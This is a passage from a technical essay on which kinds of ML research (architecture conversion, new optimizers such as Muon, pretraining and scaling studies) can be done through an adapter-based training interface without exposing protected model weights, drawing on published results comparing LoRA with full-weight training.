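The second expression separates into a part for the current token and a part for the earlier one, so the model can add up the earlier parts as it reads and keep only the running total. It no longer has to revisit every earlier token to produce the next one.

The team first froze the original model and trained $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ so that each linear attention layer gave nearly the same output as the layer it would replace. For an 8-billion-parameter model, these functions had about 16.8 million parameters. The team then swapped in the new attention and trained the model to predict text, using rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices. The two steps used 40 million tokens in total. Earlier methods updated all the parameters in at least one stage and used 20 to 100 billion tokens on 7-billion-parameter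 models.

Neither step was enough alone. With both, the converted Llama 3 8B averaged 73.1 on a set of standard tasks, compared with 74.2 for the original. The larger models recovered less of their lost performance. Under the same compute budget, earlier methods had left the converted 70- and 405-billion-parameter models behind the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The new method closed about 78% of that gap.

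A Tinker-like interface could support the second step almost as written, because that step needs a small adapter on the attention layers and the ordinary next-token loss. It could not support the first step, which inserts new functions and trains them on the outputs of individual layers. A lab could divide the work between the operator and researchers. The operator would install the new attention, train it to imitate the old attention, and offer the damaged model as a new base model. Researchers would then compete to repair it with adapters.

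It is less clear whether adapters could have replaced DeepSeek's second stage. Thinking Machines suggests a very rough rule for supervised learning that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training data has tokens to learn from. By that rule, DeepSeek's 943.7 billion tokens would require an adapter almost as large as Inkling itself. The rule probably overstates the need here. DeepSeek used the same kind of data as in the old model's long-context training, so the model was mainly relearning familiar material under a new attention rule. But DeepSeek wanted a model no worse than the original, and Zhang and colleagues didn't reach that standard with the largest models.

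### Architecture's share of progress

If architecture contributes little to progress, a lab gives up little by excluding it from the interface. Redwood Research has the impression that architecture has been "a minority of the algorithmic improvement since the invention of the transformer", the design behind nearly all current language models. Redwood was considering how bad it would be for an architecture to leak, but the estimate is also relevant to how much a lab gives up by excluding architecture research.

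*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this. It measures progress by compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if an old method needs ten times as much computation as a new one to reach the same result. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations, extrapolated to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, and could account for a gain of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be compared as logarithms.

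| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| The other innovations counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

Excluding the invention of the transformer, the gain is 3.7 × 2.6, or about 9.6. The better balance between size and data accounts for 58% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't an architectural change. Architecture accounts for less than the remaining 42%, because the last row also includes changes to the training recipe.

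These figures leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it may come from better data and tokenizers, errors in the extrapolation, or many small innovations that they didn't test. If the whole factor came from untested architectural changes after 2017, architecture's share could rise to 68%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the measurement doesn't settle how much architecture contributed.

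A more recent comparison is consistent with Redwood's impression. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better models gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, better models account for about a third of the total gain, and that third includes optimizers, learning-rate schedules and other changes besides architecture.

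Redwood's estimate looks right for ordinary gains in training efficiency since 2017, but it is a poor guide to what a lab might lose. The transformer was a change of architecture, and it outweighed everything else in the table. A lab that had restricted its researchers to LSTMs in 2016 would have excluded the most valuable project of the period. Nobody knows whether another change of that size is coming, and an average over the years since 2017, a period without one, doesn't help predict it.

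Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out much of the value of architectural work. DeepSeek trained its model on nearly a trillion additional tokens to add sparse attention, and the model ended up about as good as before. By this measure the change made training less efficient, although the model then needed much less computation to process long texts. Patel and Han argue that model research has mainly made it possible to use more computation, by removing problems such as unstable training and running out of memory. They count sparse attention and mixture-of-experts among the important examples. They also expect better data to matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained, in which case model improvements would account for a larger share of progress at the frontier.

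The measurements are also getting old. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. These figures can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of data, computation or optimizers, but they are a good reason not to assume that proportions measured up to 2023 or 2025 still hold.

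### What small models can settle

The exclusion matters less if researchers can do the same work on a proxy model, as they can for many changes. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, with and without several popular improvements made after 2017, including new activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps between matrices) and new ways of encoding a token's position. The gap between the old and new versions hardly changed with scale. Researchers can therefore use a small model to estimate roughly how much refinements like these help, provided that they test the changes together. The separate gains in the study, including the gain from moving away from LSTMs, multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

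The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. It was a factor of 7.9 at an easy target for the loss, 29 at a harder one, and about 77 at the amounts of computation available in 2017. A researcher who trained a single small model would have seen a useful improvement but badly underestimated the advantage at larger scale. Training a series of small models of different sizes works better because it shows whether the gap is widening, and the transformer's advantage was already visibly growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

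Extrapolating from such a series is risky, though. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how labs should divide computation between model size and data, and they recommended too little data. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error partly to the small model sizes. They also say that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, and a lab would discard these after the first test on a small model.

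*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a simple model of an extreme case, in which capability $C$ depends on the quality of the algorithms $A$ and the training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

With $T = 10$, improving $A$ from 20 to 40 leaves $C$ at 100. With $T = 40$, the same improvement doubles $C$ from 800 to 1,600. If many good ideas behaved like this, tests on small proxies would reject them. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the historical pattern, that developers found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. If so, researchers who had to work on small models might find more improvements that show up at that scale.

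Researchers can also use a smaller proxy model to develop a conversion for a trained model. *LatentIndex* (2026), for instance, tested a new kind of indexer on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using the same sequence of a warm-up with the main model frozen and then sparse training. A proxy is enough to find errors in the code, compare designs and choose a training recipe, but it can't guarantee that the recipe will work on the largest model. Zhang and colleagues converted smaller models by training all the new attention layers together, even though the later layers could have 200 times the error of the earlier ones. When this approach failed on the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, they had to train the layers in separate blocks.

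The final conversion of a protected model therefore has to use that model's own weights, and someone has to be able to diagnose any failures. This work suits a small team with a recipe already tested on proxy models. Once the converted model is on the server, other researchers can use the interface to compare its answers with the original's.

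## New optimizers

Adapter-based training interfaces obstruct research on new optimizers because they run the operator's optimizer and apply it only to an adapter. Their fixed forward pass, which excludes most architecture research, is not an obstacle here, because a new optimizer changes how a model learns but adds no layers or matrices to it.

### What AdamW's settings can imitate

For each trained parameter $\theta$, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient $g$ and of its square:

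$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, so AdamW scales them up in the early steps. It divides the first by $1-\beta_1^t$ and the second by $1-\beta_2^t$, and a hat marks the results. It then updates the parameter:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks the parameter slightly at every step. A parameter with a steady gradient of 0.01 and one with a steady gradient of 0.0001 both move by about $\eta$ per step. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, the average gradient is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves.

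The user's program sends Tinker all these settings with every call to `optim_step`, along with an optional limit on the overall size of the gradient. The program can therefore follow any learning-rate schedule, even one that reacts to the loss during the run. Tinker can also reload a checkpoint without its running averages, so a researcher can study the effect of resetting them partway through a run.

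Extreme settings turn AdamW into other optimizers. With both betas at zero, $\hat m_t$ is the current gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is its absolute value. Leaving out weight decay, the step becomes

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is sign descent, in which every parameter moves the same distance and the gradient determines only the direction. It works as long as $\epsilon$ is much smaller than the gradients. The default $\epsilon$ is $10^{-12}$, according to the documentation of Tinkex, a third-party client library.

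If $\epsilon$ is instead much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, the denominator is nearly constant:

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\hat m_t$$

With a large $\epsilon$, Adam is effectively gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. For gradients of around 0.001, $\epsilon = 10$ and $\eta = 1$ give a learning rate of 0.1, and the denominator varies by only about 0.01%. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero removes the momentum. Also setting a very low limit on the gradient's size gives another method, in which the server shrinks every gradient to the same length, so only its direction affects the update.

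Most other optimizers are unavailable through these interfaces. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compares AdamW with ten alternatives, none of which AdamW's settings can reproduce. Even Lion, one of the simplest, moves each parameter by the sign of an average of gradients over many steps. AdamW can use the sign of the current gradient, but once $\beta_1$ is above zero, it divides the average by something other than the average's own size, so the result is no longer just a sign.

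Thinking Machines doesn't document whether the server accepts extreme values. *tinker.types.AdamParams* lists the settings as ordinary decimal numbers without specifying permitted ranges. Tinker's reference page for the training calls describes the optimizer as identical to AdamW in PyTorch, a machine learning library, which allows zero betas and any non-negative $\epsilon$. The extreme settings therefore probably work, though the server may have its own checks. Users can test this by running two training steps with both betas and the weight decay at zero. If the settings work, nearly every entry of the adapter matrix that started at zero should then be $-2\eta$, $0$ or $2\eta$, up to rounding.

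### Muon works on whole matrices

AdamW treats a matrix as a list of separate numbers. Muon, the best-known of the newer optimizers, uses the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running total of the gradient matrices, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$, and splits it into simple patterns, each of which is a column times a row. The strength of a pattern is called its singular value. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths roughly equal, a step known as orthogonalization:

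$$M_t = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,UV^{\top}$$

$\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and dropping it sets them all to 1. A few strong patterns usually dominate a language model's gradients. According to PyTorch, Muon has an advantage because orthogonalization gives rarer patterns, which may be important, a bigger share of the update.

Calculating the patterns exactly at every step would be slow. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, use the standard shortcut, which needs only matrix multiplications. They scale $M_t$ down and then apply the following formula five times:

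$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\top})X + c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

With $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, a singular value of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. It then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1 in practice.

A small example shows why no AdamW setting can do this. Muon turns these two gradient matrices into very different updates:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.32\\-0.32&0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

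The top-right entry is 1 in both gradients. Muon doesn't change the corresponding weight in the first case but moves it by $0.32\eta$ in the second, because a different entry has changed sign. AdamW calculates each weight's step from that weight's own gradients, so it would move the weight equally in both cases. The limit on the gradient's size can't produce the difference either, because the two gradients have the same overall size.

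Muon is also harder to run because it needs whole matrices. Large training runs split each matrix across many processors, and AdamW can update the pieces independently. NVIDIA wrote software that assigns whole layers to processors instead. In its test on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, the model's own computation ran only about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW. Users of a remote training service never see this kind of engineering, which is a large part of optimizer research.

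### Muon on an adapter is a different optimizer

An operator could offer Muon for adapters, but it would do something quite different there. Write $O(\cdot)$ for orthogonalization, and leave out momentum. Muon on the full matrix changes $W$ by $-\eta\,O(G)$. Muon on the two thin matrices uses their separate gradients, and to a good approximation changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big[\,O(GA^{\top})\,A + B\,O(B^{\top}G)\,\Big]$$

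For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $O(G)$ can contain 4,096 patterns of equal strength. At rank 16, $GA^{\top}$ has only 16 columns and $B^{\top}G$ only 16 rows, so each term in the brackets has at most 16 patterns. Together they have at most 32, or 0.8% of 4,096. At the first step there are only 16, because $B$ is still zero. The patterns also differ in strength, because multiplying by $A$ and $B$ after the orthogonalization stretches them unevenly.

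The limit of 32 applies to every optimizer that trains a rank-16 adapter. The uneven strengths are easier to fix. Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves the model unchanged, but it doubles the first term in the brackets and halves the second. *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) and *LoRA meets Riemannion* (Bogachev, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) present versions of Muon for adapters that produce the same update however $A$ and $B$ are scaled in this way.

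Cesista and colleagues trained small models to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The best learning rate for low-rank training at rank 2 was also the best for training the full matrices with Muon. If this holds for much larger models, researchers could use low-rank runs to tune Muon with less compute. The result does not show whether Muon is better than AdamW.

Adapter training can hide a difference between optimizers. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions with both Muon and Adam, the optimizer family that includes AdamW. When they trained all the weights, Adam's average score was 54.9 and Muon's was 53.1. With rank-8 adapters, Adam scored 51.6 and Muon 52.2. Muon's 0.6-point lead is too small to mean much, but adapter training alone would not have revealed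 Adam's clear lead in full-weight training. Pretraining differs even more from adapter training, because it starts from random weights and must build the whole matrix, so adapter results are not evidence of which optimizer is better for pretraining.

### Whether the gain shrinks as models grow

Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from small models, even when they train every weight. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared Muon with AdamW on models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned AdamW by grid search and reused its settings for Muon, after rescaling Muon's updates to match the usual size of AdamW's. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the computation AdamW used.

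They then trained two versions of a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, one with Muon and one with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 29.3 for the AdamW version. The two were almost level on MMLU, and Muon scored lower on a set of reasoning tasks, with 43.2 to AdamW's 45.3. They made this comparison partway through a longer training schedule, before the learning rate had fallen to its final level.

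Wen and colleagues think that much of the reported advantage of new optimizers comes from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. They tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time and trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). To reach the same loss, AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as many tokens as the other optimizers, and for Muon this ratio fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0 on standard tasks, no better than AdamW's 67.2. From fitted curves, they predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data.

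They also warn against comparing optimizers before the end of a run, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls. That is a fair criticism of the comparison at 1.2 trillion tokens. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer with little data, but SOAP and Kron, which also work on whole matrices, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

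Moonshot's own curves also suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. The fitted loss is $2.506\,C^{-0.052}$ for Muon and $2.608\,C^{-0.054}$ for AdamW, where $C$ is the amount of computation. AdamW's slightly larger exponent means that every tenfold increase in computation cuts Muon's efficiency advantage by about 8%, though rounding in the exponents means the figure could be anywhere from 4% to 12%. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that fitting the usual curve separately for each optimizer is numerically unstable, which is a reason to be cautious about long extrapolations from either team's results.

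Later work has not settled the disagreement. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, if researchers adjust the learning rate and weight decay correctly as models grow. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in how well teams tune AdamW can shift the measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, nearly the whole gap between 1.1 and 1.4. In *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), a variation on Muon's weight decay lost about nine-tenths of its apparent gain once the baseline was properly tuned. The remaining gain grew with model size, but this trend rests on only three sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters.

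The best evidence above 10 billion parameters comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. On the smaller model, with equal batch sizes, Muon scored 58.2 on a harder version of MMLU and AdamW scored 54.5, while their programming averages were the same. On the larger model, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and scored higher in programming (63.5 to 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 to 84.0). Muon's biggest advantage was that it could use very large batches, which let more processors work in parallel but made AdamW's results worse.

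These results count against the forecast that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but they don't test it directly. Both models are mixtures of experts that use only 3 and 8 billion parameters per token, and they trained on far more data than the forecast assumed. The team also matched the sizes of the updates instead of tuning each optimizer separately. Several developers have nevertheless chosen Muon for production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Muon probably still helps at large scale, but the size of the gain there is unknown, and experiments on models with about a billion parameters could not have shown it.

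A serious fault can also look harmless in a small model. SOAP runs an AdamW-like update in rotated coordinates that it learns from the gradients. The original software updated these coordinates only about once every ten steps. In Khona and colleagues' tests with large batches, this caused oscillations in a 621-million-parameter model, but they died out and the model trained successfully. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Recalculating the coordinates from the current gradient at every step solved the problem.

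Muon had a similar history. Liu and colleagues found that its gains shrank in larger and longer runs because the weights kept growing, and fixed this by adding weight decay. The fix would have been hard to discover with an adapter, where weight decay shrinks the correction $BA$ and pulls the model back towards the base model, whose weights stay the same.

### Fine-tuning a Muon-trained model with AdamW

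The choice of optimizer in pretraining can affect later work through the interface. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their Muon-trained model with each optimizer. It scored 55.7 on MMLU with Muon and 50.2 with AdamW, and 68.0 and 64.9 on a mathematics test. Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 561-million-parameter model. They measured perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of its value before, so lower is better:

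| Fine-tuning of the Muon-trained model | Muon | Adam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.023 |
| Rank-8 adapter | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.014 |

The proposed explanation is that Muon and AdamW build differently structured weights, and that switching between them disrupts what the model has learned. An adapter limits the disruption because it restricts how much the model can change. Switching doesn't always do much harm. When PyTorch fine-tuned Moonshot's 16-billion-parameter Muon-trained model, Muon scored 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than AdamW on three tests and 1.5 points lower on a fourth. An interface that offered only AdamW would therefore put researchers at a modest disadvantage on a Muon-trained model. Offering a choice of optimizers on the server would reduce that disadvantage.

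Fine-tuning can also change which pretraining optimizer is better. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with Muon. Larger models reach this point with less data per parameter. A lab that compared only pretraining losses could choose the wrong optimizer.

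### Where each study can run

Most research on pretraining optimizers doesn't need a protected model's weights. Researchers train new models from random starting points, and small models are enough to find coding errors, tune settings and reject weak ideas. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), for example, tracked the singular values of Muon's running total of gradients in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and used the trends to choose orthogonalization settings for much larger models. The researchers had to read full gradient matrices, but only those of their own models.

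| Study | Where it can run | Does it expose protected weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedules, weight decay and restarts for adapters | The interface | No |
| Sign descent and gradient descent on adapters | The interface, if it accepts the settings | No |
| A new optimizer for adapters | An open model, until the operator installs it | No |
| A new optimizer for pretraining | A series of small models | No |
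| Stability at full size | The early part of a full-size run | Only an early checkpoint |
| The best optimizer for fine-tuning all the weights | The interface, with full-weight training and a choice of optimizers | No |
| Final ranking for pretraining at full size | A complete run, followed by fine-tuning | Yes, those of the new model |

The last check is difficult because a successful run produces a new model worth protecting, and the optimizer reads and changes all of its weights at every step. Sending the gradients to researchers to run the optimizer elsewhere would be no safer, since each step would release as many numbers as the model has weights. Stopping the run early limits the danger and would catch a fault like SOAP's, which appeared near the start of training. But a shortened run can't show which optimizer is better, because the ranking may change when the learning rate falls at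 the end. A lab therefore needs a few trusted people to run the complete test on the one or two optimizers that have done best on smaller models.

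## Pretraining, scaling experiments and full-weight training

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training and by far the largest. The weights start as random numbers, and the model learns by predicting trillions of tokens. An adapter-based training interface offers only models that have finished this stage, which rules out most studies of how the weights form. If researchers want to know how a model would turn out if it had never read about virology, they can't find out by adding an adapter to a model that has. An operator could put an untrained model on the server, but the adapter would be too small to hold what a model learns in pretraining.

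### How much an adapter can hold

Schulman estimates an adapter's capacity by counting bits. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A text dataset holds about 1 bit per token, because a language model's loss is usually around 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of one half for the right token. By this estimate, a dataset exceeds an adapter's capacity once it has more than about two tokens per trained parameter.

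Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling, its 975-billion-parameter model, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. At 1 bit per token, that is 45 terabits, although the figure of 1 bit comes from text and is only a rough guide for the rest. At Tinker's maximum rank of 128, an adapter has about 6% as many parameters as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The real share for Inkling depends on the shapes of its matrices, but the same 6% gives a reasonable estimate:

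| What the researcher trains | Parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each | Share of the 45 terabits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter | 15 billion | 0.03 terabits | 0.07% |
| Rank-128 adapter | 61 billion | 0.12 terabits | 0.27% |
| All the weights | 975 billion | 1.95 terabits | 4.3% |

Even the full model has room for only about 4% of its pretraining data. Pretraining works anyway because the model learns general patterns instead of memorizing everything. Schulman acknowledges that the estimate overstates the capacity this kind of learning needs, so it is fairer to compare the adapter with the full model than with the data. At rank 128, the adapter has about a sixteenth of the full model's capacity, and a lab that wanted only that much would train a far smaller model.

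The figure of 2 bits came from ordinary networks. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured it for adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains exactly 704 bits and has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full-weight training stored 3.95. They also tested rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, on larger pretrained models. These adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the amount was still rising when the runs ended. On three Pythia models, they stored only 0.7 to 1.3 bits. Using 3.4 bits instead of 2 raises the rank-128 adapter's share of Inkling's data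 from 0.27% to 0.46%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Tan and colleagues also tested adapters on a frozen model with random weights. At first the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random model's output layer couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%. Once training could adjust the overall scale of the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on a pretrained model. So adapters can learn without a pretrained base, and their size is the main reason they can't be used for pretraining.

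Another weakness of counting tokens is that the model may already contain some of what is in the dataset. *Bits That Count* distinguishes eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. A few bits from a single example can elicit a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching takes orders of magnitude more information. Most fine-tuning is somewhere between the two. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has no existing abilities to elicit.

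### Where LoRA matches full-weight training

By the same estimate, adapters should do well after pretraining, when datasets are smaller, and worse as the datasets grow. Schulman tested this with ranks from 1 to 512, choosing the best learning rate for each condition. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports a result from a larger supervised dataset. *SRPO* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method in which the model also learns from reflections on its own attempts, and compares adapters with full-weight training. Biderman and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison for continued pretraining, in which a finished model keeps learning from large amounts of text. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes their comparison.

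| Training | Model | LoRA rank | Compared with full-weight training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the GSM and MATH problem sets | Llama 3.1 8B | As low as 1 | Same best score, within the noise | Schulman |
| Reinforcement learning on DeepMath, a larger and harder set | Qwen3 8B | Several | Almost identical progress | Schulman |
| Reinforcement learning with reflection | Not stated here | 128 | 97.8% of the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | *SRPO* |
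| Supervised, on Tulu 3 and part of OpenThoughts3 | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models | 1 to 512 | High ranks match, lower ranks fall behind during the run | Schulman |
| Supervised, on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 prompts | Qwen3 8B | 32 | 13% behind on AIME 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 2 7B | 16, 64 and 256 | Only rank 256 closes the gap | Biderman and colleagues |
| Continued pretraining | Llama 2 7B | 16, 64 and 256 | Behind at every rank | Biderman and colleagues |

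Reinforcement learning needs so little capacity because each attempt teaches the model very little. The usual update takes the direction that would make the model's answer more likely and multiplies it by a single number, the advantage. The direction doesn't depend on how good the answer was, so all the information about the score is in the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ distinguishable values, each attempt provides at most $\log_2 B$ bits, or 1 bit when answers are only marked right or wrong.

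In Schulman's MATH runs, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it could learn at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters and can store about 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts. A rank-32 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could hold the information from about 33 runs of that length, and an adapter on a model as large as R1-Zero could hold much more. Schulman predicts that adapters can reproduce R1-Zero's results. This capacity argument is weaker for long tasks with a score at every step, because each attempt provides more information.

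Tan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of training. They taught the same adapter three-digit addition, once with supervised learning and once with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter held about three times as much information specific to its training examples. The team also planted two-digit secrets in the answers. Supervised learning stored 92% of the secrets' bits and GRPO stored none, because GRPO can reward a secret only if the model happens to produce it.

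In supervised learning, how LoRA compares with full-weight training depends on the size of the dataset and how carefully researchers compare them. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-weight training, so using one rate for both is unfair to one of them. Other errors have favored LoRA. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a 2022 review found that earlier reports of parity had often used the same data to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. With separate data for each step and 10 to 20 repetitions, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

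The gap of 13% on 400,000 prompts may not be due to capacity alone. The run used large batches, and Schulman found that increasing the batch size hurts LoRA more than full-weight training, even on a set of only 10,000 examples. Raising the rank didn't help. The likely cause is that training two thin matrices whose product is the correction works differently from training the original matrix. The gap shrank to 6% after on-policy distillation, a further stage in which a stronger model grades every token of the student's own answers. Some of the remaining gap probably came from the supervised stage, since the student was already behind when distillation began.

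Adapter training produces a different model from full-weight training even when both reach the same score. In a reinforcement learning experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA changed the weights about a seventh as much as full-weight training did. It also left the embedding layer (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) and the output layer unchanged, whereas full-weight training altered both. This depends partly on settings, since Tinker lets users put an adapter on the output layer. Researchers can usually ignore the difference when testing whether a training environment makes a model better at mathematics, but they need full-weight training to study what reinforcement learning does to a model's weights.

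### Pretraining with low-rank updates

If one adapter is too small, a researcher could train many in succession, as in ReLoRA, which merges each adapter into the weights before starting a new one. A rank-128 adapter can change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in at most 128 independent directions, so covering all 4,096 takes at least 32 rounds. An interface could support this if the operator merged each adapter on the server, but every user would then need a private copy of the full weights, and the operator could no longer run many users' inputs through one shared base model.

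*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares ReLoRA and four other low-rank methods with ordinary pretraining. The experiments used models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters, trained on web text, and ranks of 128 and 256. Two of the other four methods keep the full weights but restrict the optimizer's updates, and two change the design of the matrices. ReLoRA is therefore the only one of the five that resembles what an adapter service does.

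None of the five methods produced a model equivalent to the ordinary one, even when the models predicted text about equally well. One test blended the weights of two models in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend. Blends work well when both models have reached similar solutions, but here they had higher loss than the models themselves, and the gap grew during training. (The test excluded one method whose design doesn't allow such blends.) The activations also moved further from those of the ordinary model, especially in the later layers. Models that predicted text better did not always do better on other tasks.

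The models were small, and low-rank pretraining may improve. But for now, a researcher who used ReLoRA through an interface to study how a model's internal structure forms would be studying a different structure from the one ordinary pretraining produces.

Low-rank pretraining can work well at a much higher rank than Tinker allows. In *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) replaced every matrix outside the embeddings with a product of two thinner ones and trained both from scratch. Their 454-million-parameter model matched an ordinary 780-million-parameter model for the same amount of computation. The rank was a quarter of the matrix's width, so a matrix 4,096 wide would need rank 1,024, eight times Tinker's maximum.

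AdamW made this training unstable. The largest singular value of its updates to the combined matrix was 10 to 30 times as large as in ordinary training. Janson and colleagues had to write a new optimizer that limits these updates, and Tinker's users have no documented way to submit their own optimizer. The method would also defeat the purpose of the interface. It has no frozen matrices underneath, so anyone who downloaded the two thin matrices in each layer would have nearly all of the model.

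*Bi-Phase Training* (2026) takes another approach, training only some of the parameters of a model with an ordinary architecture. It came close to full pretraining in tests on several model sizes, and larger models needed a smaller fraction of their parameters trained. Methods like this may make pretraining cheaper, but they still start from random weights and produce a complete new model.

### Scaling studies

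A scaling study measures how results change as researchers increase a model's size, training data or computation. Labs use these studies to plan large training runs and decide which ideas to test further. Whether an adapter-based interface can support a scaling study depends mostly on whether the study scales pretraining or the training that follows.

Janson and colleagues' paper contains a typical study of pretraining. They trained low-rank models with 47 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 million to 90 billion tokens, and looked for the best model size $N$ and number of tokens $D$ for each amount of computation $C$:

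$$N \propto C^{0.479}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.521}$$

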